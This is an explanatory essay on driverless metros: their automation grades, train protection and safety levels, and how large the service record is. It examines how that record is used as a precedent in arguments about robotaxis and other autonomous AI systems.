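# Driverless metros as a precedent for claims about autonomous AI systems

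## What is a driverless metro, and how long is its record?

A driverless metro is an urban railway whose trains run without a driver and, in the fullest form, without any staff on board. Computers start each train, control its speed, stop it at the platform and work the doors, while people in a control centre monitor the line. The first such line opened in Kobe, Japan, in 1981, and by the end of 2023 sixty cities had at least one.

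The record of driverless metros often comes up in arguments about self-driving cars and other autonomous AI systems. Some people cite it as evidence that machines can safely take over work on which lives depend. Others conclude only that the trains are safe because they run on fenced tracks where very little unexpected can happen. Judging either argument requires knowing what the trains do without staff, which part of their control system prevents accidents, and how much operation the record covers.

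### Grades of automation

Railway engineers classify trains by how much of the work staff still do. The international standard IEC 62267 has five grades, from 0 to 4. It breaks the running of a train into tasks, such as keeping trains apart, driving, watching the track, working the doors and dealing with emergencies, and shows for each grade whether staff or equipment carry them out. The standard's table appears in the Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail safety regulator. In outline:

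| Grade | Name in the standard | Work left to staff on the train | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | On-sight operation | Nearly everything, including keeping a safe distance by eye | A street tram |
| 1 | Non-automated | Driving, watching the track, doors, emergencies | Tyne and Wear Metro |
| 2 | Semi-automated | Watching the track, doors, emergencies | Victoria line, London |
| 3 | Driverless | Emergencies, and often the doors | Docklands Light Railway, London |
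| 4 | Unattended | None | Paris metro line 14 |

People use "driverless" for both of the top two grades, but only the lower one has a member of staff on every train. On the Docklands Light Railway, nobody sits at the controls, but the staff member aboard can respond at once if smoke appears or a door jams, and can drive the train by hand if the automatic system fails. Paris line 14 has nobody in that role, so controllers must learn of a problem through alarms, cameras and intercoms, then deal with it remotely or send someone. The Docklands safety record is therefore evidence about automatic driving with staff aboard, and doesn't show that trains are safe without them.

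A grade describes how a railway operates as well as what its equipment can do, so the difference between grades need not lie in the technology. According to the Office of Rail and Road, the builders of the Docklands line made it capable of unattended operation, and it could run at grade 4 if required.

People remain part of grade 4 (usually written GoA4) too. In the standard's table, the equipment "and/or" staff in the control centre detect and manage emergencies. A simpler table in the *World Report on Metro Automation 2018*, from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), lists operation during disruption at grade 4 only as "Automatic", which makes the trains look more self-sufficient than the standard requires them to be.

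### Protection, driving and supervision

Three layers of equipment control an automated train. Automatic train protection keeps trains apart and enforces speed limits. Automatic train operation drives the train, accelerating, braking and stopping it at the right spot along the platform. Automatic train supervision manages the whole service by setting routes, spacing trains out after a delay and showing controllers the state of the line.

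Protection is the safety-critical layer. On most modern lines each train reports its position by radio, an arrangement called communications-based train control, which UITP found on 72% of the automated length in 2018. Trackside computers then set a limit the train must not pass, for instance a little short of the train in front. Many times a second, the onboard computer calculates the distance the train would need to stop. This distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the train's speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes take effect and *a* is the guaranteed braking rate. At 80 km/h, with a delay of two seconds and braking of one metre per second squared (round numbers, for illustration), it is about 290 metres. When the track left before the limit, minus a safety margin, shrinks to the stopping distance, the protection equipment cuts the motors and applies the emergency brakes, whatever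 the driving layer is commanding.

Because protection overrides the other layers, engineers can build those layers to a less strict standard. A fault in the driving layer may make a train overshoot its platform, and a fault in supervision may send it to the wrong terminus, but neither should be able to make it hit the train ahead. The division is less clear at grade 4 than at lower grades, because the equipment on an unattended train takes on another safety function, checking that nobody is caught between the train and the platform edge, which a driver or attendant used to do.

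Railway standards rank such functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. In EN 50129, the European standard for electronic signalling, SIL 4 covers rates from 10⁻⁹ up to, but not including, 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for each function. The upper limit is one failure in 100 million hours, or roughly 11,400 years. A thousand trains running 18 hours a day would accumulate about 6.6 million hours a year, so a function with a failure rate just below that limit would fail dangerously somewhere in the fleet about once every 15 years.

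These rates apply to random faults, such as a worn-out component. Nobody can calculate a comparable rate for mistakes in the design or software, because a programming error is either present or not, and if present it causes trouble whenever the right conditions occur. For these errors, the standards call for strict development methods and independent checking. A SIL 4 rating for software therefore means that engineers wrote and checked it in a demanding way, not that anyone ran it for 100 million hours and counted the failures.

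### The size and age of the record

According to RailUK, a rail trade publication, the world's first fully automated line opened in Kobe in 1981. Lille, in northern France, followed in 1983 and Vancouver in 1985. Paris line 14 opened in 1998, and engineers had mathematically proved a large part of its protection software correct. The early systems mostly used small trains, but UITP reported that by 2018 three quarters of the total length of automated lines carried trains with room for 300 passengers or more.

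Cities have also converted older lines. UITP dates the first two big conversions to 2009, in Nuremberg, and 2012, on Paris line 1. On 30 October 2026, a converted suburban railway joined Sydney's metro. Driverless trains there now run on 66 km of continuous track, according to Xinhua's *New Sydney rail line opens to commuters* (2026). Conversions are still the exception, because it is hard to automate a line while passengers are using it. In 2018, UITP expected them to make up less than 7% of growth over the following decade. Most of the record therefore comes from lines designed for unattended trains from the start.

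The total length at grade 4 at the end of 2023 was probably 2,279 km, or 11% of the world's metro length, the figure given in UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025). A commonly quoted figure for 2023 is lower, at 1,686 km, or 9%. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* takes it from a study by UITP and the consultants Roland Berger. Neither publication explains the difference. The lower figure may be from before 2023, because UITP puts the automated length at 1,720 km at the end of 2021, and 1,686 km would have been 9% of all metro track in that year.

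*Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro* (2026), a study by RATP Dev, the international arm of the Paris metro's operator, gives the latest worldwide estimate. It describes the network as "exceeding 2,300 km", with about 1,000 km of that in China. The Chinese figure is almost certainly too low. CAMET, the national industry association, counted 1,925 km running at grade 4 in mainland China alone on 30 June 2026 (*2026 年上半年中国内地城轨交通线路概况*, 2026). CAMET's count includes other kinds of urban rail, but they cannot account for much of the difference, since metros made up all but about 42 km of the 499 km of fully automated line that opened in China in 2025. Replacing RATP Dev's 1,000 km with CAMET's count and keeping its other regional figures would bring the world total to roughly 3,300 km, though the dates and definitions do not quite match.

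Definitions also differ in ways that affect estimates of how much trains have run with nobody aboard. UITP's 2018 report counted lines designed to operate without staff on the train, which could include lines where the operator still chose to put someone on board. CAMET distinguishes the 2,074 km of fully automated line from the 1,925 km of it that runs at grade 4. Tianjin's line 8 recently joined the grade 4 lines. *越来越多中国城市应用全自动无人驾驶地铁*, a Xinhua report by 毛 and 包 (2026), describes the line as about 23 km long, with trains that start up, leave the depot, run, stop and operate their doors without human action.

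Driverless metros have been in public service for forty-five years, but most of the record is much more recent. UITP counted only 205 km of automated metro in 2000. If one adds up its year-end lengths from 2000 to 2023, so that a kilometre open for ten years counts ten times, nearly half of the total comes from the last five years. The Chinese lines are newer still. CAMET's *城市轨道交通 2025 年度统计和分析报告* (2026) lists 1,984 km of fully automated line at the end of 2025, of which 1,817 km had been added in the previous five years. There is therefore little evidence yet of how the equipment and software on the world's largest automated network will age.

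### Fixed rules in a closed system

Classic metro control contains no machine learning. Engineers wrote the rules that keep the trains apart, and anyone with the documents can read them. The stopping-distance formula above is one such rule. Under another, in the British guidance, a train must be unable to leave a platform until no emergency alarm is outstanding, every door is proved closed and clear, and the equipment detects no obstacle. The same inputs should always produce the same result, which an inspector can check against the written rule.

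Metros are starting to use AI, though mostly outside the systems that control braking. RATP Dev recommends it for maintenance, where software looks for signs that a part is about to fail, and for helping controllers supervise the line. An error in either use could cause a delay or a missed repair, and might eventually affect safety, but it would not directly change the point at which a train has to brake.

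Written rules are enough for a metro because the railway is close to a *closed system*, meaning that people have built and controlled its surroundings so that only a short, known list of situations can arise. A metro is partly closed by definition, since UITP counts a railway as a metro only if it has an exclusive right-of-way, which keeps cars and cyclists off the track. The trains follow rails, one organisation controls all of them, and on many lines walls with sliding doors separate the platform from the track. But the system is never completely closed. Passengers drop things and lean on doors, and rails get wet. At the end of 2018, nearly a quarter of stations on automated lines had no platform doors and relied mainly on sensors to detect people on the track.

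A city street is part of the *open world*, where nobody can list every possible situation in advance. A car there may meet a child in a costume, a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. No engineer can write a rule that picks out every pedestrian from raw camera output, so developers of automated cars use *learned components*. These are parts of a system, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. A network that has processed millions of images of people may recognise the child in the costume, but its developers cannot point to the line of code that makes it do so or tell from the code when it will fail.

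Discussions of automated transport often treat these technologies as one. *Dubai's self-driving transport strategy*, a case study from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, lists AI, cameras and laser sensors alongside communications-based train control, and cites the Dubai Metro as evidence of automated transport at scale. The metro is evidence of automation at scale, but only for train control, one of the technologies listed.

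The move from metros to automated cars adds learned components and replaces a closed system with the open world. Either change can happen without the other. A metro line could add a learned component, such as a camera system that looks for objects on the track. Its surroundings would still be simple, but nobody could fully read its rules any more. Engineers can also use fixed rules in the open world, as they do when they fit a tram with a device that limits its speed on bends. Those rules are readable but may not cover what happens. An automated car in city traffic has both problems, and the metro record offers little direct experience of either.

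## Who cites the metro record, and to prove what?

People use driverless metros to support at least four arguments, which lead to very different conclusions about cars and other machines. In brief:

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Trains have run safely without drivers for decades. They are safe because machines are more dependable than people. | People can trust machines to work without a human in charge. |
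| Tracks | Trains are safe because dedicated tracks keep away nearly everything unexpected. Roads do not. | The record is weak evidence about cars. |
| Slow spread | Trains are easier to automate than cars. After half a century, most still have drivers. | Automation of cars will also be slow and partial. |
| Proof | Railways demand evidence that a control system is safe before it carries passengers, although their task is easier than driving on roads. | Carmakers should adopt the railways' methods. |

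A person can accept more than one of these arguments. An engineer might think that tracks explain the trains' safety and still want carmakers to copy the railways' methods. But the trust argument and the track argument rest on competing explanations for the good record, the machine itself in the first case and its surroundings in the second.

### Trusting machines

The fullest version of the trust argument is an article from about the start of 2017 on The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. Its author pointed out that London's Docklands Light Railway had run as a driverless service since 1987, with 99% of services leaving on time, and then moved on to driverless vehicles in general. The author argued that machines are more predictable than people because they "don't have minds of their own", that engineers can check that a machine suits its task before releasing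 it, and that a computer will never be drunk, angry or busy with a phone. The author accepted that computers may improvise badly, but thought this mattered less than getting ordinary situations right every time, because those are far more common.

That last point is the best part of the argument, and it can be written as an inequality. Suppose a machine makes dangerous mistakes only in unusual situations, and all dangerous mistakes are equally bad. Let *u* be the share of situations that are unusual, *m* the chance that the machine handles an unusual one dangerously, and *h* the chance that a human driver handles any given situation dangerously. The machine is safer whenever *um* < *h*. On a metro, walls and fences keep *u* tiny, so even a machine that cannot improvise at all may be safer than a human driver. In city traffic, *u* is larger and *m* is hard to measure, and the metro record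 doesn't supply either number.

The Docklands line is also a poor example for this purpose, since its trains carry staff and punctuality is not a measure of safety.

Few named companies or politicians argue openly from metros to cars, let alone to AI in general. The ITU's case study of self-driving transport in Dubai comes close, since it appeals to the city's metro. Among companies, the closest is Keolis Downer, an Australian joint venture of the French transport operator Keolis. Its brochure *Autonomous shuttles* (2017) says that Keolis draws on its leadership in running "traditional transport systems" as it develops services with automated vehicles. That claim is about experience in running transport services and does not mention the safety of driverless metros. London politicians talk about driverless trains often enough that Bull, in *The Political Myth of the Driverless Tube Train*,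 calls the phrase "both meaningless and meaningful", but they are talking about the Underground, not cars.

People who run driverless trains tend to make a narrower claim. Vance Tsuda, project director of Honolulu's Skyline metro, said in McMurray's Associated Press report *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026) that automation had not caused any crashes or injuries there. Tsuda argued that a person is far more likely than the system to overlook an open door and clear a train to leave. Tsuda's evidence and conclusion both concern driverless trains, though Skyline has been open for only three years.

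People who cite driverless trains to reassure others may still be less comfortable with driverless vehicles on the road. In 2016 a reader of the transit blog Human Transit vowed never to use driverless transport. Another replied that airport shuttles and Vancouver's SkyTrain already had no drivers, but added that these seemed "much more palatable" than a driverless vehicle on the open road.

### From "automated" to "AI"

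Loose wording helps the trust argument spread. If trains, cars and chatbots are all called "AI", a safe train seems like evidence that the others are safe too. The same wording can also make a train seem like evidence against AI.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online monitor of incidents and hazards involving AI. One entry, *Washington Metro Approves Full Automation of Red Line Trains Amid Safety Concerns*, covers a $913 million plan to run the line without onboard operators and classes it as an "AI Hazard". The explanation, labelled "AI generated", begins with "AI or automated systems" controlling the trains. Three sentences later, this has become "an AI system" that could plausibly lead to harm. The text in between gives no reason to think the line will use AI rather than ordinary train control. McMurray, who reported on the same plan,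 wrote of computers and automation but did not call any of it AI.

The OECD warns readers not to treat these entries as its official views, and one doubtful entry does little harm. But a researcher who used the monitor to count AI hazards would include a plan for train control that provides no evidence about learned components. Anyone who counts forty-five years of metro service among AI's achievements makes the same mistake with successes instead of hazards.

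### Tracks as the explanation

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, wrote in an email to the Christian Science Monitor that "tracks – especially dedicated tracks – are an important simplifier that automated road vehicles don't enjoy." He is quoted in *India's driverless Metro*, a page from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

Engineers on the System Safety mailing list, a forum for people who work on safety-critical systems, have made stronger claims. Cook (2013), in *underground trains without drivers*, called road traffic "a different ball game", because on a railway "you know what is on the line". Morgan (2019), in *Interesting new publication about safety for autonomous vehicles*, made the strongest claim, that all the safety advantages autonomous trains have over autonomous cars come from being confined to tracks.

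Morgan gave two examples from the London Underground. One is the interlocking machine, a frame of notched bars that fit together only in combinations corresponding to safe settings of the signals and points (the movable rails that send a train one way or another). The other is a glass tube of mercury hung at the entrance to tunnels that are too small for some trains. A train that is too big breaks the tube, which cuts off the power. Both devices work because a train can only go where the rails lead.

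Still, "all" is too strong, as Morgan's own account of the interlocking shows. The notched bars cannot stop a train from hitting another train ahead of it on the same track. The rails don't prevent that collision either, and they stop the following train from steering around the one in front. Automatic train protection has to keep the two apart.

Trains are easy to automate mainly where other people and vehicles cannot reach the track. In TransportXtra's *Autonomous Tubes and buses, but train drivers have job security* (2014), the British transport specialist David Begg expected railways with mixed traffic to keep needing drivers. He said the problem was the line of sight and the huge distances that trains need to stop, "not technology". An engineer on a forum of Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology pointed out that even a human driver can very rarely avoid an obstruction by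 braking.

The Docklands line, which The Conversation cited as a reason to trust driverless vehicles, was originally planned for trams, some of which would have run for more than a kilometre along existing streets. The development corporation favoured driverless trains, which would give the area a more futuristic image. But according to *London's New Railway*, an article written during the planning, driverless trains could not run along streets, because only a human driver could respond to an emergency such as a pedestrian tripping on the tracks. The planners therefore had to choose between driverless trains and running on streets.

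The track argument correctly explains much of the trains' safety, but a system can be more or less closed. The transit consultant Jarrett Walker, writing on Human Transit in 2016, quoted the vehicle researcher Steven Shladover, who said that limiting the situations an automated vehicle must handle makes automation much more feasible. Developers of automated cars do this by choosing an *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which they intend a vehicle to work. A robotaxi company that serves only a few mapped cities gains a little of the metro's simplicity, although it still cannot keep pedestrians off the road.

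### What sceptics expected in 2018

In Undark in 2018, the computer scientist and science writer Jesse Dunietz used the slow spread of driverless trains to question the prospects for self-driving cars. Experiments with automated subways and freight trains dated back to 1962, and trains pose far fewer technical problems than cars, yet most train cabs still had people in them. Dunietz thought the reasons were more social and economic than technical, and wrote that the same pressures "could prevent cars and trucks from ever being fully autonomous".

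One pressure to keep crews was that removing them often saves little. A former executive of the American railway CSX told Dunietz that seven two-person crews were enough to take up to 300 truckloads across the country on one freight train. A company that removes the driver may also have to take the blame for any accident. Unions could delay change for a long time too. Firemen, who fed the boilers of steam locomotives, stayed on as compulsory crew for more than two decades after diesel engines replaced steam. Dunietz also expected automated cars to keep needing human help, and quoted the MIT researcher Ashley Nunes, who could not find a single safety-critical system without real-time human oversight.

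On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, predicted that driverless taxi services would reach a major US city no earlier than 2021, ten such cities no earlier than 2025, and 50 of the 100 biggest no earlier than 2028. Brooks added a comparison with trains later, in *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I* (2023), noting that autonomous trains were still not widespread and that those in service had completely separate tracks.

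Christian Wolmar, a British writer on railways, was even more doubtful. In the preface to *Driverless Cars* (2018), he wrote that a truly driverless car, one that could take someone to the office and then go home to drive the children to school, was "decades away" and might never be possible. He based this view more on problems on the street than on the history of trains. In an interview with The Register, *Brit transport pundit Christian Wolmar* (2018), he described the "Holborn Problem", named after a London Underground station where rush-hour crowds spill into the road. He said a car that always stopped for pedestrians would sit there for hours.

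### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, provided 15 million rides in 2025. It was providing more than 400,000 a week by February 2026 and operated in 15 US cities by late October (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). In California alone, it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

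Wolmar's forecast of "decades" now looks too pessimistic, at least in the cities that Waymo serves. The hard part of the school-run test is driving home empty and then carrying someone else. Waymo's cars do this every day, and 47.9% of their miles in California between July and September had no rider aboard. The forecast still stands only for a privately owned car that can go wherever its owner needs it.

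Brooks's forecasts have held up better. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Waymo served five major cities in 2025, half of the ten that Brooks had thought impossible before that year. The 50-city forecast also looks safe. Even if Waymo opened in all 15 more US cities it lists as "up next", it would serve only 30. But "not before" forecasts are easy to satisfy, since they come true whether the delay is short or long.

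Dunietz was right that the cars would still need people. Brooks counts three groups who intervene at Waymo: customer agents who take calls from riders, other staff who send instructions to cars that cannot resolve a situation, and gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. Hubbard reported 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter, about four for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. In 2018 Wolmar cited tests by Uber in which the driver intervened about every 0.8 miles. Comparing the two figures gives only a rough idea of how much has changed, because Uber's interventions came from drivers who sat in the car and could take the wheel.

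Waymo's service is also still limited in where it can go. The company stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents and began to return at the end of July. On 11 November, California's motor vehicle department restricted it from freeways again, and within a week the company had suspended driverless freeway rides across the country, according to FutureSearch's forecasting page *waymo weekly paid rides q4 2026* (2026).

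When a reader challenged Wolmar to admit that he had been wrong, he replied in *Are driverless cars still on a road to nowhere?* (2026) that he still thought he was on the right track. In *London is the big test for driverless cars* (2026), he described cycling past a test car that had stopped in a one-way street, apparently unable to determine whether a car being parked was in its way. He expects the technology to fail on the crowded streets of London, Rome or Madrid. Success in American cities does not rule this out, and London's couple of dozen test cars still have safety drivers.

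### Why robotaxis overtook American trains

Supporters of the slow-spread argument seldom state its premise, that whatever delayed trains will delay cars at least as much. This proved false in the United States. McMurray reported in October 2026 that almost every American transit system still requires an operator on board, and that companies such as Waymo, Tesla and Zoox have overtaken rail transit in automation. Companies moved faster on cars even though they were the harder technical problem, so most of the delay on the railways must have had causes other than technical difficulty.

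Labour costs are probably the most important factor. A train with 600 passengers needs one driver, while 600 people travelling alone by taxi need 600 drivers, so removing the driver saves far more per passenger in a taxi. Dunietz saw this in 2018 and named taxis among the services where automation would pay off soonest. The economic half of the argument that automation would spread slowly was therefore a reason to expect robotaxis to spread quickly.

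Another cause is the cost of refitting old lines. Washington's plan for the Red Line would cost nearly $1 billion, including barriers to keep passengers off the track, and trains could not run without a worker in the cab before 2033. In London, the government made pandemic funding conditional on a study of driverless Underground trains. The study found that conversion would cost a great deal and bring very little benefit, according to a news report reposted on Slashdot as *TfL Abandons Plans For Driverless Tube Trains*. Conversion would not even prevent strikes, because the trains would still have staff on board.

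A robotaxi company can instead add cars one at a time to existing streets. This is also expensive. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But Waymo could draw on a $16 billion funding round in February and a $5 billion loan in October, while public transit has to compete for tax money. McMurray reported that budget cuts will soon halt Jacksonville's driverless Skyway indefinitely.

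Unions have more power over a transit agency that already employs drivers than over a company that starts without any. John Samuelsen, president of the Transport Workers Union, told McMurray that unions had fought off automation in New York and elsewhere. His objection was partly about safety, because passengers on an unattended train might have to evacuate themselves beside an electrified rail. Union opposition is therefore not always a non-technical obstacle.

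Liability has not stopped the robotaxi companies, although they too have removed the driver who might have shared the blame. The public may also judge them less harshly than public transit agencies. David King, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, told McMurray that people accept failures from private companies that they would not tolerate from the state. Washington's transit chief, Randy Clarke, said that a fatal collision in 2009 had "paralyzed" plans for further automation for many years, even though the equipment that drives the trains was not at fault.

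Technical obstacles remain on some railways. *Smart trains with no driver* (2018) described the remaining challenges in automating trains as "mostly technical", but the engineer on the IET forum said the obstacle was "Money money money". They probably disagree partly because they refer to different kinds of railway. A metro in a tunnel needs less new technology than a main line with level crossings and freight trains.

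The claim that trains were slow to become driverless also fits old networks better than new ones. China has added most of its fully automated lines within about five years. A city building a new line avoids much of the cost and disruption of converting an old one. The slow automation of trains is therefore not a reason to expect the same of cars, though people who argued that it was were right that automation would be partial and would still involve people.

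### One premise, several conclusions

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that rail is easier to automate than road. Baruch Feigenbaum, of the libertarian Reason Foundation, used the premise to criticise public transit. Feigenbaum told McMurray that it should be much harder to automate a vehicle on the road, with all its obstacles, than one on fixed rails, yet "the transit world is where innovation goes to die". Smith used the same premise to warn that success on rails does not transfer easily to cars. Walker used it to argue that cities should expect a promising future for driverless transit.

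Brooks thinks self-driving cars could have arrived much sooner if cities had also equipped the roads for them. Earlier changes in transport, such as railways, freeways and airports, came with huge changes in infrastructure, but makers of driverless cars assumed that the roads would stay as they were and the vehicle would do all the work.

These writers share the premise, so it cannot settle their differences, and each relies on a further claim. Feigenbaum has to assume that transit agencies should have automated by now, which the London study gives some reason to doubt. If conversion is very expensive and saves little, keeping the drivers may be sensible. The criticism is stronger for new lines, which can be automated without rebuilding a working railway. Smith needs only the claim that roads lack the protection of dedicated tracks, which none of these writers disputes. But that claim does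 not establish how safe a particular car is, which requires evidence from the road.

### Copying the railways' methods

The proof argument involves almost no comparison between roads and tracks. Bruce Hunter, another member of the System Safety list, made the argument in a remark that Morgan quoted in reply. Hunter wrote that the safety of autonomous vehicles "does seem to miss the rigour of driverless trains", even though cars lack the advantage of tracks.

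That rigour includes a written specification of what the system must and must not do, as well as the strict development methods and independent checking behind a SIL 4 rating. The strongest form of the argument is that if engineers demand this much evidence for a train on a fenced track, they should demand at least as much for a car among pedestrians. If anything, the greater difficulty of driving on roads strengthens this argument.

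Morgan objected that tracks solve the problem "almost entirely in physical engineering", and that nobody should expect software engineering to do better without them. Hunter and Morgan could both be right, because rigorous methods may be necessary for a safe car but not sufficient.

A railway engineer can require that no train ever passes the limit set for it, but people do not agree on what carmakers would have to prove to show that a car is safe. Wolmar complains that Waymo and others define safety as avoiding collisions, which leaves out a car that stops in the road and gets in the way of an ambulance. A stopped train rarely causes that kind of trouble. Carmakers and regulators who wanted to copy the railways would first have to decide when, where and for how long a car may stop.

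## What takes the driver's place on an unattended train?

On an unattended train, the driver's job is split among fences and walls, switches and computers, and people in the control centre and the stations. This split matters to anyone who cites metros as a precedent, because a wall or a door switch is much easier to trust than a system that has to recognise a person.

### The driver's tasks

Drivers watch the line ahead for people and objects. On an unattended metro, most of this work is unnecessary because tunnels, viaducts and fences keep people off the track between stations, and walls with sliding doors keep them off it at most platforms. Obstacle detectors deal with people or objects that get past these barriers. The Office of Rail and Road expects British operators to use detectors where safety requires it and it is reasonably practicable. Their range should increase with the train's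 speed so that it has room to brake. A detector with a learned component needs a different kind of assurance. If unattended running stops for more than 24 hours, the operator has to send a train over the whole line before passengers return. If that train has no driver, it runs empty and slowly enough to stop for anything its detector finds.

On a line with automatic train protection, the driver has little to do with keeping trains apart, so removing the driver does not change how one train avoids the next.

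*Who drives the driverless train?*, by the train manufacturer Alstom, explains that trains use beacons on the track to stop in exactly the right place at stations. The doors can open only when the train is standing there with its brakes on. If they close on a bag or an arm, they open and try again. After a set number of failures, they stay open and a controller gets an alarm. The controller cannot send the train off with a door unlocked, because the rule against it applies to people as well as computers. Honolulu's project director worried that a person might overlook an open door, and this interlock stops the train from leaving if that happens.

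Looking after passengers takes more people. Under the guidance, every carriage has an intercom to the control centre, and the train raises an alarm if the intercom breaks. When a passenger sets off an emergency alarm, the picture from the nearest camera appears on the controller's screen. Before the train leaves its last stop for the depot, the operator must make sure nobody is still on board.

When a train breaks down, staff have to go to it. They can drive it slowly from a control desk on board or move it with another train. Operators in the control room can also drive it at low speed if they have a clear view of the track. Nuremberg retrained drivers as service staff who help passengers in stations and step in when a train has a problem, according to *Automation Myth #1*, a paper from the European Union Agency for Railways (2022).

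The standard's table lists twelve functions. On a rough count, equipment can carry out eight of them using information it already has or can measure directly, such as positions, speeds and whether a door is locked. The other four depend on detecting an event: an object on the track, a person on the track, someone caught beside the train, or an emergency such as a fire. The way the line is built makes the first three rare, and the control centre is largely responsible for handling emergencies.

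### Who lets the train start again

Equipment can stop an unattended train automatically, but a person generally has to restart it after an unusual event. If an obstacle detector has applied the brakes, the British guidance requires an authorised person to record the suspected cause, how staff resolved it and that it is safe to continue. The same rule applies after a passenger forces a door open.

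Controllers therefore make most of their difficult judgements about trains that are standing still. They may have minutes to study the camera pictures, where a driver would have had seconds, and they don't need fast reactions to prevent a collision. But *Automation Myth #1* warns that the control centre must receive all the information needed to assess a situation correctly, including some that a driver would have picked up by being there.

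The guidance requires the evacuation plan to be at least as effective as having staff on board, but it does not set a number of controllers per train. An operator with few controllers could meet that standard if it had enough staff close to the line, while a full control room would not help passengers much if nobody could reach them.

### Stopping as a safe state

A *safe state* is a condition that a system can always fall back to without danger. For a train, this is nearly always standing still with the brakes on.

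If a train loses power between two stations, the limit on how far the next train may travel stays behind it, so the next train stops in time. If the stopped train's radio has failed too, the computers keep the track closed until equipment or staff establish where the train is. The fault delays trains further back, but nobody has to notice the stopped train to prevent a collision.

Missing information is also a reason for a train to stay stopped. A train that has stopped between stations is not allowed to move until its onboard system confirms that moving is safe. If no confirmation arrives within a set time, the operator treats the train as failed and starts to recover it.

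Few other vehicles can fall back on stopping as safely as a train can. An article in Rail Engineer on automatic driving on main lines compares the railway with Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. According to the article, if drivers and signallers misread a failure on the railway, the worst outcome is that the service comes to a standstill. That is true only while the protection equipment works, and the equipment failed in Washington in 2009.

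Trains also need more distance to stop on slippery rails. In the earlier example of a train at 80 km/h, halving the braking rate to 0.5 metres per second squared would lengthen the stopping distance from about 290 metres to about 540. Protection is safe only if the train can brake at the rate used in its calculations. The guidance therefore calls for equipment that detects slippery rails and alerts controllers, who need a plan for running trains in those conditions.

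### Fire, tunnels and live rails

Stopping a train is not always safe. If it is on fire in a tunnel, stopping may leave passengers in smoke, a long walk from the nearest exit. Under the British rules, a passenger alarm therefore stops the train at once only if part of the train is at a platform. If the train is already between stations, the alarm goes to the controllers, who direct it to the next station or another suitable place where help can reach it. Trains must also stay out of any tunnel or station with a known fire unless an authorised person decides that they can pass safely.

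Evacuation is harder to automate than driving. Samuelsen, the transport union president, told McMurray that self-evacuation beside an electrified rail would be "a disaster". Under British guidance, if someone opens a door without permission, the train makes an emergency stop, controllers learn of it so that other trains can stop too, and the system cuts the electricity. If all of this works, the rail should no longer be live when people climb down. They still face a drop to the track and a walk in the dark, and some may be unable to manage either. Cutting the current could also strand other trains, whose passengers may then try to get out.

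The American operators in McMurray's report did not really answer Samuelsen. Clarke, Washington's transit chief, said workers would still be needed to respond to emergencies, but did not say how soon they could reach a train in a tunnel. Tsuda pointed to Honolulu's three years without an injury, but this is weak evidence about evacuations because they are rare. Washington and Los Angeles plan platform barriers or doors, which protect waiting passengers but not those leaving a train between stations.

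An attendant is already on the train, while roving staff must travel to the line and then along it to reach the passengers. For a short train close to a station, this may add a few minutes. If a train carrying a thousand people stops in a long tunnel, the delay could be long enough that passengers start to leave by themselves.

### What drivers noticed in Helsinki

Drivers do some work that appears in no list of tasks. *Hidden roles of the train driver* (Karvonen et al., 2011) reports three related studies of drivers on the Helsinki metro, which was due to be fully automated in 2014. The drivers anticipated events around the train, interpreted them and reacted, and passed information between other people in the metro system. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that automation could harm the service and raise safety issues if nobody took over these roles.

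This is a reason to look for missing tasks, not evidence that driverless metros are less safe. A companion paper, *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work* (2010), drew on interviews with 12 people and observation of four, all chosen by the metro organisation, and acknowledged that the small number might have affected the results. Drivers may also be inclined to describe their work as more than pressing buttons, although the observations partly guard against that. The papers studied a metro with drivers, so they could not show what would happen without them.

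Helsinki has not provided the test either. Its metro operator, Kaupunkiliikenne, was still recruiting and training drivers when it published *Become a driver*. The city apparently once planned to keep staff on the trains even without drivers. An undated page from the British union branch RMT London Calling described a plan to replace 83 drivers with 130 lower-paid guards, who would often work in pairs for their own safety.

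Undark reported in 2018 that train crews in New York often report an unusual sparkle ahead or a strange motion on a stretch of track. The Office of Rail and Road now asks operators to consider who or what will notice track defects, damaged equipment and severe weather when there is no driver, and who will respond to passengers' behaviour. Sensors and cameras can cover the items on such a list, but they are less likely to cover one that nobody thought to include.

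### A robotaxi beside the train

A robotaxi also has no driver on board, but its designers could not remove as much of the driver's work in advance.

| Driver's task | Unattended metro | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for people and objects | Fences, tunnels and platform doors keep most of them away | The car has to recognise and avoid them |
| Keep a safe distance | Trackside computers set a limit for each train | The car predicts what other road users will do |
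| Work the doors and set off | The train cannot move until every door is locked | The car checks, and sometimes a worker has to come and close a door |
| Look after passengers | Alarms, cameras and intercoms to the control centre | Support staff on the car's screen or the phone app |
| Deal with something unusual | The train stops and a controller authorises the restart | The car can ask a remote assistant, but decides for itself |
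| Recover from a breakdown | Staff or another train move it | Staff or a tow truck fetch it |

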